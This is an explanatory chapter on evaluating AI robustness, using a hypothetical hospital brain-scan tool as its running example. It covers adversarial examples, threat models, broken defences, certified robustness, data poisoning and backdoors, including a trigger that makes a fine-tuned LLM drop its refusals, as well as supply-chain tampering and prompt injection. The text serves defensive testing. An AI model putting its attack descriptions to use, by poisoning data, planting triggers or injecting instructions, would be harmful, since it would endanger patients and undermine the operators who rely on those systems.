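This kind of test requires someone to suspect a particular shortcut. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) describes how to find affected cases without knowing the shortcut in advance. After training, the developer alters every training image in the same way and records which of the model's answers change. Answers tend to stay the same for images that fit the shortcut and change much more often for the exceptions, which the model has learned individually. Kumar tried this on Waterbirds, a set of photographs in which most waterbirds appear against water and most land birds against land. Giving the exceptions more weight in training raised accuracy on the worst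 group from 57.3% to 80.8%. With the correct group labels, accuracy on that group reached 85.8%.

Inspecting a model's internals is currently a less dependable way to find shortcuts. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) describes detecting shortcuts as a significant challenge for current methods, which often fail on unfamiliar data.

### When the system meets unfamiliar input

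No list of changes will be complete, so testers should also check whether the system detects input unlike its training data. Some detectors compare each new input with the training set, while others use the model's confidence in its answers or measurements from inside the model. The hospital can test a detector by, for example, mixing children's scans with ordinary adult ones and counting how many of each it flags.

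Detectors that rely on a model's confidence can miss the most dangerous cases. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) points out that many such detectors fail when the input contains a strong shortcut, because the model remains highly confident in its wrong answer.

Even a perfect detector would show only that a scan is unfamiliar. The tool might miss 2% or 15% of bleeds on such scans, and the hospital would have to test it on them to find out. If a radiologist immediately reads every unfamiliar scan, the tool's errors may do little harm, but a new scanner that handles a fifth of the hospital's scans would add 2,000 urgent readings a year. Some systems have nobody to take over, such as Lohn's example of a car with no steering wheel whose only passenger is asleep. The car has to swerve or stay on course, however unfamiliar the scene is.

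How a system fails can matter as much as how often it fails. In *DriveVLM-RL* (2026), three driving methods trained in one simulated town completed 5.8% to 14.3% of their trips in four other towns. The method with the lowest success rate also had the slowest collisions, averaging 4.9 kilometres an hour, compared with about 11 for the other two. A detector that correctly marked all four towns as unfamiliar would not have shown this difference.

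Labels for unfamiliar data are expensive, so some researchers try to estimate accuracy without them. One method trains two copies of a model with different random seeds and measures how often they agree. On familiar data, the copies agree about as often as each is correct. Agreement also falls on unfamiliar data. D'Amour and colleagues found that pairs of their ResNet-50 copies disagreed on about 25% of standard photographs and 51% of photographs showing the same types of object in unusual settings. But *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) notes that the relationship between agreement and accuracy does not hold for every kind of change, so the hospital would need some labelled scans to check the estimate.

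Lohn suggests grading inputs by how far they are from the training data, then estimating how often the system will meet each grade and how often it will fail there. If 95% of bleeds appear on familiar scans, where the system misses 2%, and 5% appear on very unfamiliar ones, where it misses 30%, the overall miss rate is 3.4%. This estimate depends on accurately forecasting how often unfamiliar scans will arrive, and it assumes that no attacker is choosing them.

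## Testing against attackers who alter the input

An attacker who chooses the inputs undermines any argument based on a representative sample of cases. They can search for or make an unusual scan that the brain-scan tool gets wrong, and use it whenever they like. A failure that would happen by chance once in a million scans can then happen every time.

Suppose the hospital has chosen Use B, where nobody reads the scans that the tool clears. Someone alters 1 in every 1,000 scans that show a bleed, and 90% of the alterations make the tool miss it. (All figures for the tool are illustrative.) The altered scans alone add this much to the miss rate:

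0.001 × 0.9 = 0.0009, or 0.09%

That is nine tenths of the 0.1% that Use B allows, so the tool could miss only about 0.01% of the unaltered bleeds. To show this with 95% confidence, the hospital would need almost 30,000 bleeds without a miss, which would take a century at 300 a year.

Even this average is misleading, because the attacker chooses the victims. At a hospital with 300 bleeds a year, altering 1 in 1,000 means altering about one patient's scan every three years. That patient has a 90% chance of a missed bleed, while everyone else faces the ordinary risk. The hospital also cannot use past scans to predict how often attacks will happen. If the attacker alters 1 bleed in 100 the following year, tampering alone raises the miss rate to 0.9%, nine times the limit, even though the tool has not changed.

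A claim about attacks should therefore cover how often a stated kind of attack succeeds when tried, not how often people will try it. To make such a claim, the hospital has to describe the attacker.

### Writing a threat model

A threat model describes who might attack, what they want, what they know and what they can change. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) report *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) provides a vocabulary for writing one. It classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage at which they happen, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

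An attacker may want to stop people from using the system (an availability breakdown), make it give wrong answers (an integrity violation), or extract private information about the model or its training data (a privacy compromise). Attackers may control the training data, the model, the source code or the inputs to the deployed system, or they may only be able to send queries and see the answers. NIST also lists a restriction called a label limit, which means the attacker cannot choose the labels on the training data.

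In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the system, including its defences. In a black-box attack, they know little or nothing beyond what they can learn from queries. In a gray-box attack, they have partial knowledge. Altering the input to a system already in use is called evasion. Tampering with training data (poisoning) and hiding instructions in text that a language model reads (prompt injection) require other checks.

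The hospital might write down two attackers:

| | Intruder on the hospital network | Former employee of the vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Stage | In use | In use |
| Goal | Integrity: make the tool miss one patient's bleed | Integrity: cause many misses and ruin the vendor |
| Can change | Scans on their way from the scanner to the tool | Scans in an archive that several hospitals share |
| Knows | Which product the hospital uses (black-box) | The weights, threshold and defences (white-box) |
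| Can query | A few dozen scans before someone notices | Any number, on a stolen copy |
| Cannot change | The scanner or the model | The scanner or the hospital's copy of the model |

Each entry is a claim that needs its own evidence. For example, the limit of a few dozen queries holds only if someone at the hospital monitors them. The limit would be useful, because recent black-box methods typically need under 1,000 queries, according to Vassilev and colleagues. But the intruder may not need any queries. In a transfer attack, they could train a similar model, work out an alteration that fools it, and try the same alteration on the hospital's tool.

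Testers often assume a white-box attacker even when they think one is unlikely. Vassilev and colleagues explain that this tests the system against the worst case. It also means the hospital does not have to show that nobody will ever steal the weights.

The threat model should also state how noticeable an alteration can be. In Use A, a radiologist reads every scan and will investigate any that look altered, so the intruder has to leave the scan looking normal apart from the bleed. In Use B, nobody looks at a cleared scan, so the intruder could replace it with a healthy person's.

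Crude methods like this are common in practice. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages that passed 4,600 uncertain cases to human analysts. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among them, mostly images that attackers had cropped, masked or blurred. US prosecutors said a New Jersey man had worn wigs to get fake driving licences past a face recognition service, as part of a $2.5 million fraud. A threat model that covered only invisible changes would have left out both kinds of attack.

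### How adversarial examples work

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that the model gets it wrong. The textbook version looks for the most damaging change within a size limit:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here x is the original scan, y is the right answer, f is the model, and δ is the change to each pixel. The loss, L, measures how wrong the model's output is. The size of the change, ‖δ‖, must not exceed ε. Researchers measure it in several ways, such as the largest change to any one pixel or the total distance √(δ₁² + δ₂² + …).

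A simplified model shows why tiny changes can have a large effect. Suppose the tool multiplied the brightness of each pixel by a weight and added up the results. A scan of 512 by 512 pixels has 262,144 of them. Let brightness run from 0 to 1, and let every weight be either 0.0001 or −0.0001. An attacker may change each pixel by at most 0.01, which few people would notice. If they darken every pixel with a positive weight and brighten every pixel with a negative one, all the changes push the score in the same direction:

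262,144 × 0.0001 × 0.01 ≈ 0.26

A scan that scored 0.50 now scores 0.24, below the tool's threshold of 0.3, so the tool does not flag it. If a tester instead brightened or darkened each pixel by 0.01 at random, most of the changes would cancel out, and the score would typically move by only about 0.0005. A tool can therefore pass every test with random noise and still fail against an attacker who adds less noise than the testers did.

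Real networks are more complicated than a weighted sum, but they often respond to small input changes enough like one for the same method to work. Training calculates how changing each weight would affect the model's error. A white-box attacker does the same calculation for the pixels, changes them slightly in the direction that increases the error, and repeats this while keeping the total change within the limit.

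This search may not find the worst change. If it finds a change that fools the model, the model is vulnerable. If it finds nothing, either no such change exists or the search was too weak.

### Attacks on a superhuman Go program

High average performance does not protect a system from attack. KataGo, the strongest open-source program for the board game Go, plays far better than any human, but researchers trained another program that beat a 2022 version in 97% of games. The attacking program steered KataGo into building a ring-shaped group of stones. KataGo misjudged the danger to such groups, which let the attacker capture the ring. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that the attack could succeed even when KataGo used up to 10 million steps of search per move. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned to win this way without a computer's help.

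*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. They considered Go a favourable case for the defender because the program is already superhuman, the attacker can make only legal moves, and people can easily explain to a novice how to avoid the trap. Their attackers could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights.

KataGo's developers had already tried the first defence, including positions from the attack in training. The retrained program resisted the original attacker, but Tseng and colleagues then trained new attackers against it. One won 91% of games against a December 2023 version using 512 steps of search. It exploited a different weakness from the ring, tricking KataGo into giving away two stones for no benefit. Training that attacker took 6% as much computing as training the defended program. Another attacker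 used a larger form of the ring and won 56% of games against a May 2024 version using 65,536 steps.

For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The final program lost only a few per cent of its games against the attacks it had met in training. But a new attacker, trained with less than 5% as much computing, beat it in 81% of games at 512 steps. At 65,536 steps, the last attacker from the nine rounds still won 42% of games. For the third defence, they replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, which also lost to ring attacks.

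The training did increase the computing needed for some attacks. Against the program from the nine rounds, the new attacker needed slightly more than four times as much computing to succeed at 1,024 steps as at 256. This helps if the likely attackers have small computing budgets. But a vendor that has trained its model on every known attack has shown only that those attacks no longer work well. In Go, attackers kept finding variants of the same trap that seemed almost identical to human observers and still beat the retrained program.

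### Road signs and commercial image models

The best-known physical attacks are on road signs. In 2018 researchers showed that a few black and white stickers could make a network misread a sign, and others later printed whole signs designed to be misread. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) describes its attack, which used altered speed limit signs, as the first successful physical attack on a commercial recognition system. These results drew wide press attention, but most of the research tested academic models rather than cars on sale.

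Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four car models from 2023 and 2024. They reproduced three published attacks that hide a sign from the recognition system and prepared each one using two public networks. They drove the cars past altered stop signs and 25 mph signs at 5 miles an hour on the roof of a car park. They tested 30 combinations of attack, network, car and sign, three times each.

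Two combinations succeeded every time, both by hiding a stop sign from the same car, and the other 28 never succeeded. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original research, which transferred the attacks between academic models. The attack with the highest published success rate, 89.8%, failed on all four cars.

Wang and colleagues suggest that memory is a major reason. When they showed three of the cars a sign for one second and then hid it for a minute, the cars still responded to it as they drove past the spot. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment when the car could detect the sign. If an attack works 90% of the time at each of ten independent moments, it hides the sign for the whole approach only 35% of the time. Memory helps an attacker who wants the car to detect a sign that does not exist, because one detection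 is enough. An attack that works only 10% of the time at each of ten independent moments would succeed at least once 65% of the time.

Memory cannot explain the whole result, because the one car without it resisted every attack and the car that failed twice had it. The sample for each combination was also tiny. An attack that fails in three out of three trials could still have a success rate as high as 63%, at 95% confidence. Wang and colleagues also prepared the attacks on public networks, without adjusting them to each car. The results are good evidence that published attacks mostly fail when used unchanged against an unfamiliar car, but much weaker evidence about an attacker who rents that car for a month and keeps improving the sign.

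Attacks on digital images have transferred much better. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) altered pictures slightly so that commercial AI models would mistake them for something else. They prepared the alterations on public image models, using techniques about ten years old. They made hundreds of attempts to get six commercial models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, to misidentify a person or accept a prohibited image. Between 22% and 100% of the attempts succeeded, depending on the model and the task.

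The two studies differ in the models, the attacks and what counted as success, so their percentages are not comparable. But part of the gap between them probably comes from how the image reaches the model. A printed sign has to work from many distances and angles, through a camera the attacker does not control. Zhang and colleagues could send the exact pixels they had calculated. An intruder on the hospital's network could do the same, so an attack on the brain-scan tool would be more like theirs than like the printed signs used against the cars.

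### Defences that later failed

Researchers have proposed many defenses against adversarial examples, and others have broken most of those they examined closely. In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting altered inputs. Vassilev and colleagues cite later work showing that detecting an altered image is about as hard as classifying it correctly, though detection had seemed easier. Detectors of unfamiliar scans, which a hospital might use to guard against ordinary changes, therefore offer little assurance against an attacker, who can look for an alteration that fools both the model and the detector.

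In 2018 Anish Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from a leading machine learning conference and found that seven relied on what they called obfuscated gradients. The attacks used to test these defences followed the gradient, which measures how each pixel affects the loss. A defence can disrupt the calculation of the gradient without making the model more robust. For example, software might round every pixel to one of a few brightness levels before the model receives the scan. A tiny change then usually has no effect on the score, so the gradient is zero and the attack has no direction to follow, even though damaging changes still exist. Athalye and colleagues ran the model with the defence in place but used a smooth approximation of the defence to calculate the gradient. They broke six of the seven defences completely and one partly.

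Researchers knew about this problem by 2020, when Florian Tramèr and colleagues circumvented 13 more defences. They had no single attack that worked on all of them, so they studied how each defence worked and designed an adaptive attack, meaning one made to fit that defence.

The pattern continued in 2025. Some defences add noise to an image and then clean it with an image generator, which is meant to remove the attacker's changes along with the noise. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review by an independent researcher, reports that the claimed robustness collapsed when Kassis and colleagues correctly calculated the gradients through the whole cleaning process and tested enough random runs. This happened even with versions that cleaned each image several times and took a majority vote.

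Adversarial training has held up better. At each step of training, a program searches within the allowed limit for the change to each image that most increases the model's loss, and the developers train the model on the altered image, with the correct label, instead of the original. The repeated searches greatly increase the computation needed for training, and the model usually becomes less accurate on unaltered images.

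Researchers compare such models by robust accuracy, the share of test images a model still gets right after a standard set of attacks. A common test uses CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten categories, and lets the attacker change each colour value by up to 8/255, or about 3% of its range. In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues reported a then-record robust accuracy of about 74% for a model that got about 94% right without an attack. Later models may have gained a few points, but an error rate near 26% is hundreds of times the 0.1% that Use B allows. In March 2025, Vassilev and colleagues still described resisting evasion without losing accuracy as an open problem.

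Robust accuracy tends to overstate how well a model resists attack, because a stronger attack can only lower the figure. Talluri describes a 2020 study in which Croce and Hein retested more than 50 defended models with a combination of four attacks. In all but one case, robust accuracy was lower than originally reported, often by more than ten percentage points. The figure also covers only one kind of change to the input. When Talluri tested leading CIFAR-10 models against several kinds, their robustness to the most damaging kind was 23.5 points lower than the average.

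### Judging a claim of robustness

The broken defences had usually passed their developers' own tests, which used attacks designed for undefended models. A claim of robustness is therefore weak evidence unless the testers knew how the defence worked and tried hard to break it. Vassilev and colleagues ask researchers who propose a defence to try to break it themselves. A hospital should also want the opinion of someone with no stake in the defence's success.

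The hospital can ask the vendor to say who carried out the attacks, whether these testers had the model's weights and code, how much time and computing they used, and what they changed after their first attempts failed. If the testers ran a standard program once and reported that it found nothing, they did not test the defence adaptively.

Some results show that the test was faulty. The attack should succeed more often as the limit on the size of the change rises, until it succeeds every time. With no limit, the tester could replace the bleed scan with a healthy one that the tool is known to clear. If the tool still appears to resist half the attacks then, the attack is not working properly. A white-box attack should also do at least as well as a black-box one, because the attacker has more information. If it does worse, the defence is probably disrupting the gradient.

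Failed attacks support narrower statistical claims than ordinary test cases do. If a tester's method fails on 300 randomly chosen scans, the hospital can be 95% confident that this method works on fewer than 1% of similar scans, but the result sets no limit on how often a better method invented next year would work. The hospital can claim only that a named team, with stated knowledge and a stated budget, failed to break the tool. This is useful evidence that attackers with fewer resources would probably fail too, but it becomes less useful as attacks improve.

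### Randomized smoothing

For some kinds of change to the input, a mathematical proof can replace the search for attacks. The resulting guarantee, called certified robustness, is that no change of a stated kind and size alters the model's output on a given input.

Randomized smoothing can provide this guarantee for almost any classifier. The hospital would make many copies of a scan, add different random noise to each, run the tool on all of them, and take the most common answer. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the tool can only answer "bleed" or "no bleed", and it gives the winning answer on a share p of all possible noisy copies, then no change shorter than the radius R can alter the vote:

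R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point, in standard deviations above the mean, that a share p of a normal distribution falls below, and R is the total distance √(δ₁² + δ₂² + …). Cohen and colleagues proved this in 2019.

The noisy copies can be pictured as a cloud of points around the scan. Suppose 99% of the points get the answer "bleed". When an attacker alters the scan, the whole cloud moves. In the worst case, all the points with the other answer lie beyond a flat boundary 2.33 standard deviations from the centre, and the attacker moves the cloud straight towards it. Half the cloud crosses the boundary only when the centre reaches it, so after any shorter move, most points still get the answer "bleed".

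With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58. The hospital cannot run every noisy copy, so it has to estimate p from a sample. If the model outputs "bleed" for all 300 copies in a sample, the no-failure formula gives 95% confidence that p is at least 0.99. The remaining 5% chance of a false guarantee is far too high for Use B, and reducing it to 0.1% takes 688 copies, all with the same answer.

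A radius of 0.58 is small for a scan with 262,144 pixels. An attacker who spreads the change evenly can alter each pixel by about 0.001 and stay within the radius. The attack on the simplified model changed every pixel by 0.01, for a total distance of 5.12, almost nine times the radius. Running more copies increases the radius very slowly. Doubling the radius with the same noise would require about 1.8 million copies to agree, even at 95% confidence. More noise would increase it faster but would also hide small bleeds. Vassilev and colleagues note that the method lowers accuracy and usually certifies only some of the test cases.

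The guarantee also covers only whether the answer stays the same. If the vote on a scan with a real bleed is "no bleed", the calculation can certify that wrong answer as strongly as a correct one.

### Formal verification

Formal verification uses logic and algebra to prove that a network has a stated property for every input in a given range. A well-known case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers trained 45 small networks to replace a table of about 2 gigabytes that listed the right advice for each situation. Each network receives five numbers describing the distance and direction of the other aircraft and the speeds and headings of both. It scores five options: no action, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

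In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues checked these networks with a program called Reluplex. Each network has 300 internal units, each of which either passes on a positive number or outputs zero. Once the program assumes which units output zero, the network reduces to linear equations, which a computer can solve exactly. There are 2³⁰⁰ combinations of units, too many to check one by one, so Reluplex rules out large groups of them together. Katz and colleagues proved that one network always advises a strong right turn when another aircraft is near and approaching from the left, within ranges they defined. Reluplex also found an input that broke another rule, which gave the developers a specific fault to fix.

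No amount of test flying could prove such a rule for every point in the range. But the proof covers only the numbers that reach the network. If an attacker falsifies the other aircraft's position, the proof still holds, but the network will give the right advice for the false position.

Engineers could write rules for ACAS Xu because each of its inputs has a plain meaning, but nobody can write a formula that picks out every possible scan with a bleed. Verifiers for image models therefore usually prove only that the answer stays the same for every small change to one particular image. The hospital could prove this for 500 old scans, but the proof would not cover next week's patients. It could also run the verifier on each new scan, if that were fast enough, but it would learn only that the answer was stable.

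Network size also limits verification. The strongest verifiers can now handle some image networks with millions of weights, provided the changes to the input are very small. Proof time depends on how the developers trained the network as well as on its size. Vassilev and colleagues describe progress beyond the first small networks but still list poor scalability, heavy computing requirements and limits on the types of calculation as obstacles. Proofs of this kind are not yet feasible for large language models, which have billions of weights or more.

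The verifier can also be wrong. Talluri cites SoundnessBench, a set of test problems that He and colleagues used to find bugs in three established verifiers. An engineer who relies on a proof should check it with a second, independently written program if possible.

### Changes that a proof leaves out

A proof about small pixel changes does not cover other changes, even ones that look trivial to a person. Suppose a patient's head is one pixel further to the left, a difference a radiologist would not see. Along the edges of the skull, perhaps 1,500 pixels change from dark to bright or back, each by 0.5. The total distance is 0.5 × √1,500, or about 19. This is more than 30 times the radius of 0.58, so the guarantee does not cover the shifted scan.

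A model that is robust to one kind of change in its input may not be robust to others. Talluri cites a study in which Dai and colleagues tested 16 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths. When they counted only each model's result against the most damaging attack, the models did worse than random guessing.

The same radius can also be too large. A faint bleed might cover 10 by 10 pixels, each only 0.05 brighter than the tissue around it. Erasing it changes the scan by a distance of 0.5. If the answer "bleed" is guaranteed for that scan within a radius of 0.58, the tool must still answer "bleed" after the bleed is erased. A limit on pixel changes is easy to use in a proof, but it does not distinguish changes that should alter a diagnosis from those that should not.

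A larger radius would do little to stop the intruder on the hospital's network, who can replace the whole scan with a healthy person's. A correct tool should clear that scan. The hospital can stop this only by making sure that the tool receives the scan the scanner took.

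## Checking for tampered data, models and instructions

Even if the hospital ensures that scans reach the brain-scan tool unaltered, an attacker may have corrupted the model before anyone tested it. A model that reads text, such as referral letters or web pages, has a further weakness, because anyone who can write or change that text can try to give the model instructions.

### Poisoning and backdoors

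An attacker may poison a model's training data to make the model wrong about some subject. A backdoor is more selective because it affects only inputs that contain the attacker's trigger.

Suppose someone with access to the vendor's 40,000 training scans adds a small bright mark to the corner of 250 scans that show bleeding and changes their labels to "no bleeding". (All figures for the tool are illustrative.) On these scans, an answer based on the usual signs of bleeding doesn't match the label, and only the mark distinguishes them from other scans that show bleeding. Training can therefore reduce the error by giving the mark enough influence to outweigh those signs. The tool works as before on scans without the mark. Months later, the attacker adds the mark to one patient's scan, and the tool reports no bleeding.

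This tool could pass the test for Use B, with 2,995 bleeds and no misses, because none of those scans has the mark. A larger test would not help, since the mark almost never appears by chance. A test on scans held back from the same tampered archive could be even more misleading. Some of them would have both the mark and the false label, so the test would count the tool's wrong answers on those scans as correct.

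Testers cannot try every possible trigger either. A 3-by-3-pixel patch with 256 brightness levels per pixel has about 5 × 10²¹ possible patterns, and the trigger could be larger or somewhere else in the image.

### How many poisoned documents an attacker needs

Anyone can publish web pages that may end up in a large language model's training text. Earlier research usually assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of that text, such as 0.1%, which would make larger models harder to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, the AI developer Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and others.

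The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. Larger models received proportionally more text, usually about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per weight. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training text. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then random gibberish. The attack succeeded if the finished model wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

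The attack succeeded at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed at every size with 100. The table compares 250 documents with the number that would make up 0.1% of the training text, based on the average of 1,680 tokens per poisoned document.

| Weights in the model | Tokens of training text | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed to make up 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,000 |
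| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 155,000 |

This is strong evidence that extra clean text does not dilute a simple backdoor, at least in models with up to 13 billion weights. The backdoor made models write gibberish, which is mostly a nuisance. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern continues for more harmful behaviour or for the largest commercial models, which are much bigger.

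Souly and colleagues planted a more dangerous backdoor in a separate experiment on fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model to a task. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger phrase followed them. Again the number of poisoned examples mattered most, and increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. The model still refused harmful requests followed by a similar phrase, so a tester who guessed almost the right trigger would probably have noticed nothing. It also did about as well on standard language tests as a model fine-tuned without poisoned examples. An attacker would find this poisoning harder to arrange, because developers often get fine-tuning examples from contractors rather than from the open web.

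The study did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training survives the later stages that turn a model into a safe assistant. In one experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

It also did not test how an attacker would get the documents into the training text, since the researchers put them there themselves. Anthropic argues that access, rather than the number of documents, was always the attacker's main difficulty, because someone who could guarantee that a developer would use a particular web page could make that page longer. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) studied this step in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They estimated whether text that outsiders post in websites' public discussion sections would remain after a developer had collected and filtered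 the pages. They conclude that this is a feasible way to poison training data, but that researchers need to check how much of the planted text gets through.

### False medical text in training data

Poisoning can also work without a trigger. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) replaced part of The Pile, a popular collection of training text, with false medical articles. According to TechSpot, they chose 60 topics from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications, and used GPT-3.5 to write the articles. They trained models on the altered text and had people review hundreds of passages the models generated.

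The researchers first replaced 0.5% or 1% of the training text, then tried much smaller amounts. Even at 0.001%, the poisoned models wrote more harmful medical text than clean ones. Tangermann's *Poison the AI Well* quotes their finding that replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens with false claims about vaccines increased harmful content by 4.8%. That took 2,000 articles, which cost US$5 to generate. The poisoned models still matched the clean ones on the standard benchmarks for medical language models, so a hospital that relied on those benchmarks would have had no reason to prefer a clean model.

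Alber and colleagues tried to repair a poisoned model by telling it to keep to evidence-based medicine, by giving it relevant research abstracts, and by training it further on 16,407 medical questions and answers. None of these significantly reduced the harmful content. However, the study's models had only 1.3 billion or 4 billion weights and, unlike commercial assistants, had no training in following instructions. The researchers accept that the results might differ for models with such training. They also altered the dataset directly, so the study does not show how many false articles would get past a developer's filters.

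They had more success checking what the model wrote. Their program breaks a passage into simple claims, such as that a drug treats a disease, and looks each one up in a database of 416,302 medical relationships. It caught 91.9% of harmful passages, but about one in five of the passages it flagged was harmless. The method needs a good list of known facts, which is easier to compile for drug treatments than for the appearance of a bleed on a scan.

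Even taken together, the two studies do not show that 2,000 false articles would corrupt a medical model of any size. Alber and colleagues, quoted by TechSpot, estimate that it would take 40,000 articles for a model trained on 2 trillion tokens. That estimate assumes that the attacker has to keep the same share of the training text as it grows. A trigger phrase may appear nowhere else in the training text, so clean documents do not contradict it. But a false claim about vaccines competes with all the accurate text about vaccines, and more clean text might well weaken it.

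### The supply chain

The hospital's vendor probably built the tool partly from other people's work. It may have downloaded a general image model from a public website and used free software libraries to train it further on scans from several hospitals. It then sends updates. Someone who tampers with the model, scans, libraries or updates can affect every hospital that uses the tool.

An attacker can tamper with a downloaded model without changing its training data. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* describes how researchers planted incorrect biomedical facts by changing 1.1% of a model's weights. They tested the method on 1,025 false facts, and the model kept its performance on other biomedical tasks.

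Insiders can also poison training data. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) describes how radiology technicians, data analysts and research coordinators can all add to medical datasets as part of their normal work. In one scenario, an insider adds 250 poisoned images to a training set of a million, and the model starts to miss early lung cancers in some groups of patients. Staff do not suspect an attack because the errors look like existing inequalities in care. Abtahi and colleagues estimate that hospitals would often take 6 to 12 months to detect poisoning, and that one compromised supplier could affect 50 to 200 institutions. These figures come from hypothetical scenarios, so they can inform a threat model but are not evidence of how often such attacks happen.

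### Five checks on data and models

The hospital and the vendor should begin with records of where everything came from. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, a US national security publication, distinguishes provenance, the origin of the data, from lineage, what happened to it afterwards. For the brain-scan tool, the records should show which hospital supplied each scan, who labelled it, who changed the label later, and which model the vendor started from. The AI security standard from ETSI, a European standards body, also covers such records. If a hospital later discovers that an employee tampered with its data, the vendor can find every version of the tool trained on that data. But complete and accurate records do not guarantee that the data is correct, since they could include false labels entered by the employee under their real name.

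A digital signature lets a hospital check that a model file has not changed since it was signed. The vendor's software calculates a short fingerprint of the file, which changes if anyone alters even one weight, and signs the fingerprint with a secret key. The hospital calculates the fingerprint again and uses the vendor's public key to check that it matches the signed one. A match does not show that the model was free of tampering when it was signed. The signature will still be valid if the vendor trained the model on poisoned scans, or if an attacker stole the key and signed a different file.

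Limiting access reduces the number of people who could tamper with the data, model or instructions. For example, the vendor can prevent the person who changes a label from approving the change, and keep the signing key away from the staff who train the model. This makes an attack by one employee harder, but two employees could still cooperate. It also doesn't protect against poisoned public data that the vendor downloaded, because the attacker didn't need access to the vendor's systems.

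Scanning looks for signs of tampering in files. Ordinary security software can find known malicious code in a library or a model file. Poisoned examples are harder to find because attackers try to make them look normal. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor, but 100 were too few. A filter that removed 60% of poisoned documents would reduce 250 to 100, but an attacker who expected the filter could plant 625, and 250 would get through.

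The training data may also contain nothing suspicious. Souly and colleagues cite work by Bouaziz and colleagues, who taught a model a chosen response to a particular prompt without including either in the training text. Other scanners examine the finished model and try to reconstruct a trigger. If one finds a small pattern that makes the tool report every medical scan as clear, the hospital has strong grounds for rejecting the tool. A scanner that finds nothing may have missed a kind of trigger it was not designed to detect.

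The last check is to retest the model after every change to the data, weights, threshold or software libraries. The hospital should use scans that it collected and labelled itself, so that a tampered vendor archive cannot also corrupt the test. Retesting can reveal a general loss of accuracy. It also gives some protection against poisoning that has no trigger, if the test includes the affected cases, but a model with a well-made backdoor will still pass.

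Abtahi and colleagues suggest also comparing the new version's answers with those of earlier versions and other vendors' models, and having radiologists review the disagreements. They have not tested this. The comparison could reveal a group of patients whose bleeds only the new version misses, but it would fail if all the models had been built on the same poisoned download.

Testing a repaired model is hard because the result can depend on the test. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained language models on false statements about countries' capitals, such as "The capital of France is Berlin". They then tested each model with direct questions and with a game in which a fixed program asks the model yes-or-no questions to try to pick the right capital from eight cities. With 1,000 false statements for each country, eight models preferred the false capital in 95.8%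 to 100% of direct questions. In the game, the program chose the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than it did when the models were trained on true statements.

The opposite mismatch, in which a model gives the right answer but acts on the false one, is more worrying for a hospital. After training on 500 false statements per country, the smallest model still preferred the right capital in 15 of 33 cases, but those 15 cases accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which the choice changed from the right capital to the false one. Two models trained only on true statements differed in this way in about 3 games. When Tian and Rizoiu retrained models on correct statements, the direct answers recovered but the decisions did so only partly. A vendor that has removed false drug information from a medical assistant should therefore test the recommendations that depend on that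 information, as well as asking about the drug.

### Prompt injection

An attacker may be able to redirect a language model without changing it. In prompt injection, the attacker places instructions in text that the model will read, and the model follows them instead of its operators' instructions.

A language model can follow instructions in a document it was only meant to read, because it receives the developer's rules, the user's request and any documents as one sequence of tokens. Developers can mark where a document begins and train the model to treat its contents only as information. This makes the model less likely to obey the document but does not reliably prevent it. Conventional software can keep instructions and data separate. For example, a program looking up a patient in a database can send the command and the patient's name separately, so a name that looks like a command is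 still handled as a name. A language model cannot separate them this way because it processes every token with the same calculation.

The brain-scan tool, which receives only pixel brightness, cannot be attacked this way. But suppose the vendor adds an assistant that reads referral letters and moves patients up the queue if they have had a fall or take blood thinners. Anyone who can add text to a letter can now try to influence the queue. The model's signature will still be valid, and the results on ordinary letters will be as good as before.

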